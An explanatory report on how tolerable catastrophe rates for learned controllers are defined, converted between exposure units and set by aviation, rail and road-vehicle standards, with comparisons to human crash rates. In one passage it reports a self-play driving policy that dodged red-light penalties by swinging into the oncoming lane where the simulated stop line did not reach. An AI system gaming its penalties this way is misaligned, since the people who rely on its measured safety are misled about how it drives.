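# Tolerable catastrophe rates in learned control and how to demonstrate them statistically

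## What is a catastrophe rate, and in what units is it counted?

A learned controller is a program that operates a machine by a rule it acquired from data or practice, rather than one an engineer wrote. Many driving systems and robots now work this way. Every such controller will sometimes fail, and some failures, called catastrophes, are bad enough that people want to know how often they happen, regardless of the average harm they do. The catastrophe rate is the expected number of catastrophes per unit of exposure, which may be measured in hours, miles or uses. A target rate is the highest catastrophe rate that a standard, regulator or designer allows.

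For example, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a program to drive a simulated car on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put it on a real vehicle. Ten times per simulated second, the program takes in the positions and speeds of nearby objects, the road lines and the traffic lights, and picks a steering angle and an acceleration. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. The program trains in episodes, each of which is one run of the task from start to end. An episode here lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds, so it contains 200, 300 or 400 decisions.

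The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with numerical rewards. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. Hitting another vehicle subtracts a coefficient between 0 and 1, multiplied by one plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. With a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 10 metres per second, a crash subtracts 1 point, as much as four waypoints earn. It also ends the car's run, which forfeits later rewards. Under this scheme, enough waypoints can offset a crash. Calling the crash a catastrophe means treating it as an event to make rare, instead of averaging its penalty with the others.

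Someone has to decide which events count as catastrophes, and practice differs widely. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, a catastrophic failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the word for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. In the video-game experiments of *Trial without Error* (2017), the experimenters chose which events to call catastrophes, such as a Pong paddle moving close to the bottom of the screen. The rate depends heavily on this choice, so it means very little unless the event is stated. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, lists 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles and about 0.01 with a serious injury or death.

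### The constant-rate model

Suppose the policy has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe at every decision, and that earlier decisions make no difference. It gets through one decision safely with probability 1 − p and through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n decisions is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Time enters through the number of decisions per hour, K. After t hours n equals Kt, and for small p and large n the expression is very nearly

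1 − exp(−λt), with λ = Kp.

Butler and Finelli set out the model in this form for flight-control programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. λ is the catastrophe rate per hour. When λt is far below 1, the chance of a catastrophe in t hours is close to λt, and most everyday conversions use this approximation.

If the probability p of a catastrophe per decision is one in a million, a 30-second episode of 300 decisions contains a catastrophe with a probability of about 0.0003. An hour has 36,000 decisions, which gives a rate of 0.036 per hour and a probability of 3.5%. Over 100 hours, the expected number of catastrophes is 3.6 and the probability of at least one is 97%. A rate is not a probability, and the shortcut of treating rate times exposure as one has failed by 100 hours, where the product exceeds 1.

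A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but we can still give it a probability of failure because nobody knows when such an input will next arrive (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). The same is true of a trained network whose weights no longer change, where the randomness comes from the inputs it receives.

The model's main assumption is that p is the same at every step. Multiplying the per-step chances of avoiding catastrophe doesn't require independence, provided each chance is conditional on no catastrophe so far. Plaut and colleagues define the chances this way and let them differ between steps. By the chain rule of probability, the product is exactly the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

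Plaut and colleagues also distinguish the average chance of catastrophe per step from the total, because the average can be small even when a catastrophe is almost certain. If the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on, the average falls towards zero and is about 0.65% over 999 steps. But the chance of getting through all 999 steps without a catastrophe is one in a thousand.

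### Exposure units and who uses them

Aviation counts catastrophes per flight hour. The FAA's "average probability per flight hour" is the predicted number of occurrences over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total operating hours. Railway signalling and machinery also use a frequency per hour, which rail engineers sometimes call the hazard rate (Rausand and Lundteigen, *Calculation of PFH*).

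An hourly rate suits a machine that runs continuously, but a reactor protection system may wait years before it has to shut the plant down. Each occasion when it has to act is called a demand, and engineers state the requirement as a probability of failure per demand. For the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, Littlewood gives this probability as one in a thousand. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the separate unit is used because a rarely used system can be broken without anyone noticing, and this does harm only if the system is still broken when a demand comes.

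IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has one table for failures per demand and another for failures per hour, with the boundary at one demand a year. Its strictest level allows between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, or between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, according to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*. At one demand a year the two ranges nearly coincide, because a year has 8,760 hours. The same chapter cautions against assuming that the demand table fits software. The table measures how likely a function is to be unavailable when needed, but a program that fails is usually still available and gives a wrong answer. Learned policies mostly fail this way too.

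Road safety rates are given per mile. Waymo reports crashes per million miles, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reports deaths per 100 million miles. Reinforcement learning research often counts per episode or gives a bare percentage. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports an at-fault collision rate of 2.1% for standard self-play, in which copies of a policy learn by driving among one another. Distance is also used in this field. Sisask and colleagues cite more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents for Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. Theorists such as Plaut and colleagues, and software engineers such as Butler and Finelli, often count failures per decision.

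The table gives one imaginary controller's catastrophe rate in all five units. The controller makes ten decisions a second, drives at 25 mph and has a 10⁻⁸ chance of catastrophe at each decision. For the last row, we assume it meets one emergency every 100 hours and fails only in emergencies.

| Exposure unit | Catastrophes per unit | Typical users |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 10⁻⁸ | Learning theory, software reliability |
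| Episode of 30 seconds | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Reinforcement learning |
| Mile | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Road safety |
| Hour | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Aviation, rail, machinery |
| Demand | 3.6 × 10⁻² | Reactor protection |

The smallest and largest figures differ by a factor of more than three million, and they describe the same car.

Converting in the other direction gives the failure probability that a target allows per decision. Butler and Finelli consider a program that receives ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. It receives 360,000 inputs in that time, so its probability of failure on each can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. This requirement is equivalent to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow ten times the failure probability per input. They call a system ultrareliable if its failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and argue that testing cannot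 confirm such rates in any practical time.

Converting a rate per mile to a rate per hour requires a speed. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a US road death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025. That is about 2.75 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 25 mph and 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ at 60 mph, so any hourly comparison of cars with aircraft depends on the speed assumed for the car. The same death rate gives roughly 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per 30-second episode at 25 mph. A collision rate of one percent or more per episode is therefore far above ordinary road risk, even though most collisions kill nobody.

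### How a unit can mislead

Episodes are the worst unit for counting catastrophes because they have no standard length. If 1% of episodes end in a crash, the rate is about 1.8 crashes per hour when episodes last 20 seconds and 0.9 when they last 40. Two groups could therefore publish the same percentage for policies whose crash rates per hour differ twofold, and a group could halve its percentage by halving the length of its episodes.

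Counting crashes per hour makes slow vehicles look safer than counting them per mile. A shuttle that averages 5 mph and crashes once in 100,000 hours would be twice as safe per hour as a car that averages 25 mph and crashes once in 50,000 hours. But the shuttle would cover only 500,000 miles between crashes, compared with the car's 1.25 million, so a passenger would run two and a half times the risk making the same trip by shuttle. For transport, the mile is usually the better unit because people travel to get somewhere.

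An hourly rate can understate risk when it includes hours in which a failure could do no harm. For example, an aircraft fault that can matter only during landing and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight averages 10⁻⁹ per hour over a ten-hour flight, even though it could do nothing for at least nine of those hours. The FAA tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour instead, which gives 10⁻⁸ per hour. Considering only flights of average length can also mislead, because a fluid leak that is harmless on such a flight may become critical on a longer one.

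Roads have the same problem, but no equally simple rule. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, and the company reweights these benchmarks towards the streets where its cars drive. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a wider gap: one crash per 800,000 km across the United States and one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Some of that 32-fold difference is probably due to how crashes were defined, since the two figures come from different studies and the national one covers only crashes reported to the police. As Littlewood argued of programs in general, reliability is defined only for a particular environment. Engineers call an automated vehicle's intended environment its operational design domain, which covers the places, roads, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to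 work.

A low rate can still mean many deaths when exposure is large. The 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles came with an estimated 36,640 people killed, because Americans drove some 3.3 trillion miles. If a controller with a rate of 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per hour is installed in 100,000 vehicles that each run ten hours a day, the fleet accumulates a million hours daily and can expect about 37 catastrophes a year. The FAA accounts for fleet size when it defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. But raw counts can't replace rates because, as Waymo points out, a growing fleet can have more crashes every year while its crash rate falls.

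### When the model breaks

A constant p means that every decision is equally likely to cause a failure, but real failures cluster. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies in the driving simulator CARLA. In about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line but before it was fully inside the intersection, which counts as a violation in CARLA but did not in training. In the other 16%, the policy avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane, where the simulated stop line did not reach. The risk of this failure is concentrated in a few decisions, and nearly all the others carry none. The average rate may still be right for a fixed mix of roads, but it will change in a town with fewer traffic lights, even though the policy is the same.

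The formula is less accurate still when catastrophes cluster in time. Suppose a fleet averages one catastrophe a year. If they occur independently, 37% of years have none. If they occur ten at a time, once a decade on average, because a storm or a bad software update affects every car at once, about 90% of years have none, and an observer with one year of data will probably see none. Failures can also spread within a single run. Butler and Finelli note that a flaw may corrupt a program's internal state and spoil later outputs, and one of the two Tartu policies does carry memory from step to step.

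Rates also change over time. US roads had 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles in the first quarter of 2014 and 1.17 in the fourth, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). For aircraft components, the FAA accepts constant rates only for the middle of a part's life, after early defects have appeared and before the part begins to wear out. Where the rate varies by flight phase, its guidance replaces λt in the formula with the sum of each phase's rate times its duration. This is easy to calculate, but the evidence is harder to get because, as Butler and Finelli observe, a tester has to estimate a whole curve instead of one number.

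### Two probabilities: δ and α

Almost every claim about rare failures involves two small probabilities that are easily confused. The allowed failure probability, δ, is the highest accepted probability that an episode (or a demand) contains a catastrophe. The error probability of a guarantee, α, is the accepted chance that the statistical guarantee is false because the data were unrepresentative, and the confidence is 1 − α.

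In an example from Littlewood, δ is 0.001 and α is 0.01. To have 99% confidence that a protection system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, a tester must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. The 99% means that a system exactly at that limit would pass the test by luck about once in a hundred attempts (0.999 to the power 4,600 is 0.01), and a worse system less often. It is not the share of demands the system handles correctly, which is 99.9% at the limit. Running a longer test lowers α for the same δ, but the machine's failure rate changes only if the machine or the place where people use it changes.

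Notation for error probabilities varies between papers, so the letters are easy to confuse. Butler and Finelli use α for the chance of rejecting a good system and β for the chance of accepting a bad one, so their β is the α defined here. Some papers on learning write δ for the error probability of a guarantee.

α is the chance of an unlucky sample, assuming the test cases represent the demands the system will meet in use. It does not account for other problems with the evidence, such as unrepresentative tests. If a tester ran all 4,600 demands under conditions milder than the real plant's, the calculation would still give 99% confidence.

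## What failure rates do aviation, rail and vehicle standards demand, and where do the numbers come from?

The best-known target is one catastrophe per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. It comes from guidance on section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules, which covers the equipment and systems of large airplanes. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has its own guidance, also numbered 25.1309. In 2024 the US regulator, the FAA, aligned its severity classes and probabilities with EASA's.

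A manufacturer lists the airplane's possible failure conditions, such as a thrust reverser opening in flight, and puts each into one of five classes according to its effects. The class determines the failure condition's maximum allowed probability.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency, in words | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | None |
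| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The limits are approximate because engineers rarely have precise failure rates for components. The FAA may accept a calculated probability of twice the limit for a major failure condition, and three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. Manufacturers don't have to calculate anything for minor failures.

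### How regulators arrived at 10⁻⁹

In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that about 10% of these accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems, so they wanted the combined rate of accidents from this cause to stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

To check a design against that total, somebody would have had to analyse every dangerous failure in the airplane and add up the probabilities. The regulators found this impractical. They assumed instead that an airplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

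10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The British put this limit into their general airworthiness requirements, and the FAA took it over in 1982.

The accident rate was a judgement about real flights, but the 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 conditions were assumed for convenience. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, says in its account of the European guidance that the hundred was assumed "arbitrarily". An airplane with 1,000 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a combined rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which equals the rate for severe accidents of every kind that the British started from.

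The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole airplane. Suppose 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in the fleet, which fits the FAA's idea of an event that nobody anticipates during the life of the type. But if the airplane has 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about six catastrophes on average. A real design would have fewer only if most of its failure conditions were well below the limit.

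### What the aviation number leaves out

With narrow exceptions, the FAA won't approve a design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. A single neural network in full control of an airplane would probably break this rule, since one wrong output could cause a crash. The FAA also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Adding a second copy of the network therefore wouldn't help much, because an input that makes one copy fail would make the other fail too, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

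The FAA applies the numbers only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable". These are mostly failures of physical parts, for which engineers have records of how often similar parts have failed. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crews' mistakes, and it exempts some cabin evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate their probability.

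For software, the FAA accepts development assurance, a set of planned activities for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and code. It does so because complex systems, unlike simple ones, have too many states to test exhaustively. The more severe the possible effects of a failure, the more rigorous the work has to be. DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, has five levels from A to E. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, while level D has 26. None of these objectives is a failure rate, so meeting all 71 does not show that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

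The scheme also depends on classifying each failure condition correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would react quickly and correctly. The limit for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the ban on catastrophic single failures does not apply. Two of the airplanes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how fast pilots respond to them, which the 2024 guidance does.

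### Rail: design targets and tolerable hazard rates

European railways also use 10⁻⁹, but as the point at which a designer may stop reducing risk. If a technical failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) requires no further risk reduction once the designer shows that the failure is "highly improbable". The glossary entry *Highly improbable* from ERA, the EU's railway agency, defines this as at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ when the failure could kill someone but would typically affect very few people.

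These targets apply to individual functions, such as detecting whether a section of track is occupied. The regulation rules out using them as targets for a country's whole railway. They matter only when a company estimates the risk of a change explicitly. A company that instead follows an accepted code of practice, or compares the new system with a similar one already in use, may not need a number.

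Signalling engineers use a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous situation rather than of an accident. A green signal in front of an occupied track is a hazard, but it leads to a collision only if a train comes and the driver doesn't stop in time. If one such hazard in ten ends in a collision, and the railway accepts 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour from this source, the tolerable hazard rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the one-in-ten estimate is wrong and every hazard leads to a collision, a signal that produces hazards at the tolerable rate will cause ten times as many collisions as the railway accepts.

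### Three ways to decide how much risk is tolerable

None of this explains why a given amount of risk should be acceptable. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes three principles for deciding how much risk to accept, each from a different country.

British practice is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The UK's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whether a risk is acceptable depends on how much it would cost to reduce it, so the same risk can be acceptable for one system and unacceptable for another.

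The French principle is GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing system it resembles, though it can be less safe in some respects if it compensates in others. The principle requires little theory, but it does require a comparable system with a good accident record, and it carries over whatever level of risk people already lived with.

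Germany's principle, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), leads directly to a number. It starts with the age group least likely to die, which is children from 5 to 15. EN 50126 puts their risk at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new technical system should not add noticeably to this, and the standard supposes that a person is exposed to about 20 such systems at once. Each may therefore contribute

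2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.

For a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains, a yearly risk of death of 10⁻⁵ equals 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on board. If the railway had only one hazard, and it killed one in ten of the people exposed to it, that hazard could occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The standard divides the total risk among 20 systems, much as aviation divides it among 100 failure conditions, and neither number came from a count. The death rate in the standard is also out of date. In much of Europe, children of this age now die at about half that rate, so recalculating would roughly halve the target.

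### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the electronic safety standard, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). An engineer works out how much a function must reduce a risk, then picks the level whose range of failure rates is low enough.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
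| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that IEC 61508 sets no numerical failure rate for software, though people often speak of "SIL 4 software" as if the program had a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The standard's rates are for random failures of complete safety functions, which always need some hardware. It treats software failures as systematic, meaning that they come from design mistakes rather than wear or chance, and for these the level determines which development methods engineers should use. Ladkin doesn't necessarily accept this distinction. It is awkward for learned controllers, because their failures are systematic in the standard's sense but researchers usually describe them by a failure rate.

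### Road vehicles: broken parts and working parts that aren't good enough

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, similarly sets target rates for random hardware failures but not for software errors. It grades hazards from A to D according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. For grade D, the highest, it suggests that random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The figure for grades B and C is 10⁻⁷. It also sets targets for the share of dangerous hardware faults that the design must catch or make harmless. Manufacturers deal with software errors through their methods of design, review and testing.

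An automated car can also crash when nothing in it has broken. Its cameras may pick up too little in heavy rain, or its designers may not have anticipated the situation it is in. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, calls these implementation and specification insufficiencies, and refers manufacturers to a separate standard, ISO 21448. Most failures of a learned driving policy are of this kind, such as when a network that is running as its developers built it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

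ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to choose an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. The manufacturer must then set validation targets, such as an amount of driving without certain events, that would show the criterion is met. The standard doesn't give a number for the criterion. A manufacturer can derive one from GAMAB, ALARP or MEM, so two companies can both comply while accepting different levels of risk.

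EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires that they be free of "unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services, and a footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to the same result. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) lists injury rates, collision rates and impact energy as possible alternatives.

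According to the JRC, the figure comes from aggregated data on EU road accidents, so it is a form of GAMAB. Under the regulation, manufacturers should also consider, where data exist, how well competent and careful drivers perform and what current technology can do. The JRC acknowledges that the footnote's figure reflects neither. It adds that manufacturers may want to allow for the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that raising the standard over time may be good practice. The JRC also recommends combining any calculated risk with qualitative arguments.

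At 25 mph, the criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate for 2025. At 60 mph, it equals about 0.17, less than a sixth of the US rate.

Aviation's 10⁻⁹ applies to a single failure condition, while the 10⁻⁷ for automated vehicles covers everything the vehicle does, so the hundredfold difference doesn't mean aviation is a hundred times stricter. The road figure is closer to the 10⁻⁷ per hour that the British allowed for all of an airplane's systems together. Even this comparison is loose, because the road criterion counts deaths and the British one counted accidents, each of which might kill hundreds. The British figure also excluded pilots' mistakes, whereas driving mistakes are most of the risk in a driverless car.

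For years the EU also capped the number of such vehicles at 1,500 registrations of each type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran ten hours a day and exactly met the criterion, they would cause about one death every two years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting the cap for cars that park themselves. It left the footnote on 10⁻⁷ unchanged, but its new rules for automated parking contain no rate. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or stand in its way. An approval authority can check this requirement in a set of test scenarios, but no amount of testing can show that the car will avoid every collision.

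### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules set their safety standard in words, requiring an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, and monitor and report how their vehicles perform after sale. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explains that the rules rely more on these measures and on the safety case than on strict pass-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

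UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the part that governs vehicle approvals will take longer. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the countries in the agreement six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. The draft becomes binding at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, so as of early December 2026 it is not yet in force.

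The level of safety required depends heavily on how authorities will interpret "competent and careful". In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed that each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies this level. Some might compare their system with a model of a reference driver, and others might assess particular kinds of behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that a vote on the guidance could come in March 2027. Until then, a manufacturer can't be sure which evidence an authority will accept, and two authorities might disagree about the same car.

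### How aviation is adapting to learned components

Development assurance works by tracing every piece of code back to a written requirement. This is difficult for a neural network because nobody can fully describe in writing what a pedestrian or a runway looks like, so developers train the network on examples instead. The resulting weights don't correspond to individual requirements. A common test of critical software checks that each condition in the code can change the program's decision. This test also means little for a neural network, which has almost no explicit conditions.

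EASA set out its approach, called "learning assurance", in a 2024 concept paper. The developer defines the conditions in which the component will operate, shows that the data cover them, documents the training, and tests whether the trained model performs well on new data and still does so on the airplane's own computer. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet reinforcement learning. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory text on trustworthy AI, which builds on this work. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has drafted a process standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, for components that finish learning before they enter service.

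This extends aviation's existing approach to software. The process becomes stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, and no one has to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for the network itself. But developers expect a trained network to get some inputs wrong, whereas a conventional program can in principle be correct on every input. The network's error rate on test data is often far above any figure in the aviation table, so the rest of the system has to prevent those errors from causing catastrophes.

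### Design aids or measurements?

Flying has become much safer since the British made their estimate. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If the average flight lasts two hours, this is about 9 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour from all causes. That rate is less than a tenth of the severe-accident rate assumed for Concorde, and slightly below the 10⁻⁷ that the British allowed for aircraft systems alone.

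This record does not measure the 10⁻⁹ target. Before an airplane is approved, engineers calculate the rate for a single failure condition rather than observe it, usually by multiplying the much larger failure probabilities of parts that they assume are independent. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations. A calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ is also not sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

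Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, goes further and argues that engineers should stop claiming such rates for software. Good developers at the time left roughly one defect in every thousand lines of code, and the best results Ladkin knew of were about one in 25,000. Ladkin estimates that testing finds only the faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, and many faults cause failures less often. In IBM's records from 1975 to 1980, a third of the reported design errors came from faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, about 44 million hours. Ladkin doesn't think following a prescribed development process can make up for the limits of testing, because nobody had shown a reliable link between such processes and software quality. Mathematical methods eliminate whole classes of errors, but in Ladkin's view they can't support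 a claim of 10⁻⁹ either.

The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because airplanes designed with them, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. This is good evidence for the combination, but it can't show how much the figures contributed. It also comes from airplanes whose designers mostly made gradual changes to systems with long service records, and learned controllers have no comparable history. For new kinds of system without enough data, the FAA advises manufacturers to build in extra caution and relax it only after service experience has supplied the missing data.

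## How often do human drivers crash, and should a machine be held to that rate?

The EU's criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour came from road accident data, and most other targets for automated cars also start from how often people crash. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), US crashes in 2024 killed 1.19 people and injured 74 per 100 million miles, and police recorded about 188 crashes over the same distance. The death rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The rate for all of 2026 may be higher, since the rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, also lower than the full-year rate.

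Crashes are rare for any one driver. Mileage and registration totals in NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* imply that the average vehicle travels about 10,650 miles a year. Combined with the National Safety Council's counts of crashed vehicles, these totals imply that an average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once in 28 years and in a fatal one about once in 5,600 years.

The average number of road deaths per mile varies widely between countries. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 7.8 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres for the United States in 2023 and 1.9 for Norway in 2024, or about 1.26 and 0.31 per 100 million miles. Great Britain had about 0.45 in 2025, based on 1,538 deaths reported by TRL (2026), a transport research company, and 342.6 billion miles of traffic from the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great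 Britain 2025*. A car that only matched average American driving would kill about four times as many people per mile as Norwegian traffic does. Drivers explain only part of that gap, because roads, speed limits and vehicles also differ.

### Building a fair benchmark

Robotaxis mostly carry passengers around cities, while a national death rate also covers trucks, motorcycles and rural highways. Motorcycles travel 0.7% of US miles, but motorcyclists make up 16% of traffic deaths. Leaving out their deaths and miles lowers the 2024 death rate from 1.19 to about 1.01 per 100 million miles.

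In 2024 Scanlon and colleagues, a team mostly from Waymo, published a human crash rate that more closely matches the driving of Waymo's cars. They took crashes from state police records and mileage from the areas where the cars operate, and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the cars were using, which excluded freeways. Waymo then uses a method from Chen and colleagues to account for where its cars drive within each city, weighting the human crash rate in each small area by the fleet's share of miles there.

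Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles in a city's centre and 2 times per million miles in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5, the rate human drivers would have with that mix. A fleet that crashes 4 times per million miles would look a third worse than the city average, although it is 20% better than people driving in the same places.

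Waymo can't extend this adjustment to time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a fleet with many late trips will look less safe than it is, and one that works mainly by day will look safer.

Police records also miss many crashes because drivers don't report them. In a 2023 report for NHTSA, Blincoe and colleagues estimated that 31.9% of injury crashes and about 60% of crashes that only damage property go unreported. (Waymo's site gives 69.7% for the second figure in one place, which seems to be a misprint.) An analyst can correct for this by dividing the police count by the share of crashes that are reported, which multiplies injury crashes by about 1.47 and damage-only crashes by 2.5. Adding 32% to the injury crashes would make up only about two thirds of the shortfall.

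The correction is uncertain because it uses a national estimate, and reporting habits differ between cities. Waymo applies it to crashes with any injury, but not to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. If people fail to report some of those crashes too, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison slightly understates the safety of Waymo's cars relative to human drivers.

Another approach leaves the human figures unchanged and removes the machine's most trivial crashes. Companies have had to report far smaller bumps to NHTSA than most people would report to the police, although the agency raised the threshold in June 2025. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 22% were or might be reportable.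 They didn't judge this by repair costs, because a light knock can destroy an expensive sensor.

Their method depends on judgement, so the result depends on who does the reading. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test, which marked 26.8% of a comparable set as reportable or possibly reportable. Using that share would raise the machines' estimated crash rate by about a quarter.

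Objective signs of severity can mislead too. Jang found 791 crashes in which a tow truck took away only the automated vehicle and 159 in which it took away the other party's. But operators also tow cars that have little damage but can't resume driving themselves, so the difference doesn't show that the automated vehicles were damaged more. Injury counts can mislead because about half of the driverless vehicles in crashes were empty, which spares people from injury but isn't evidence of better driving. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those with driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless vehicles that had a passenger raises the 28% to 44%.

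### Crashes and crashed vehicles

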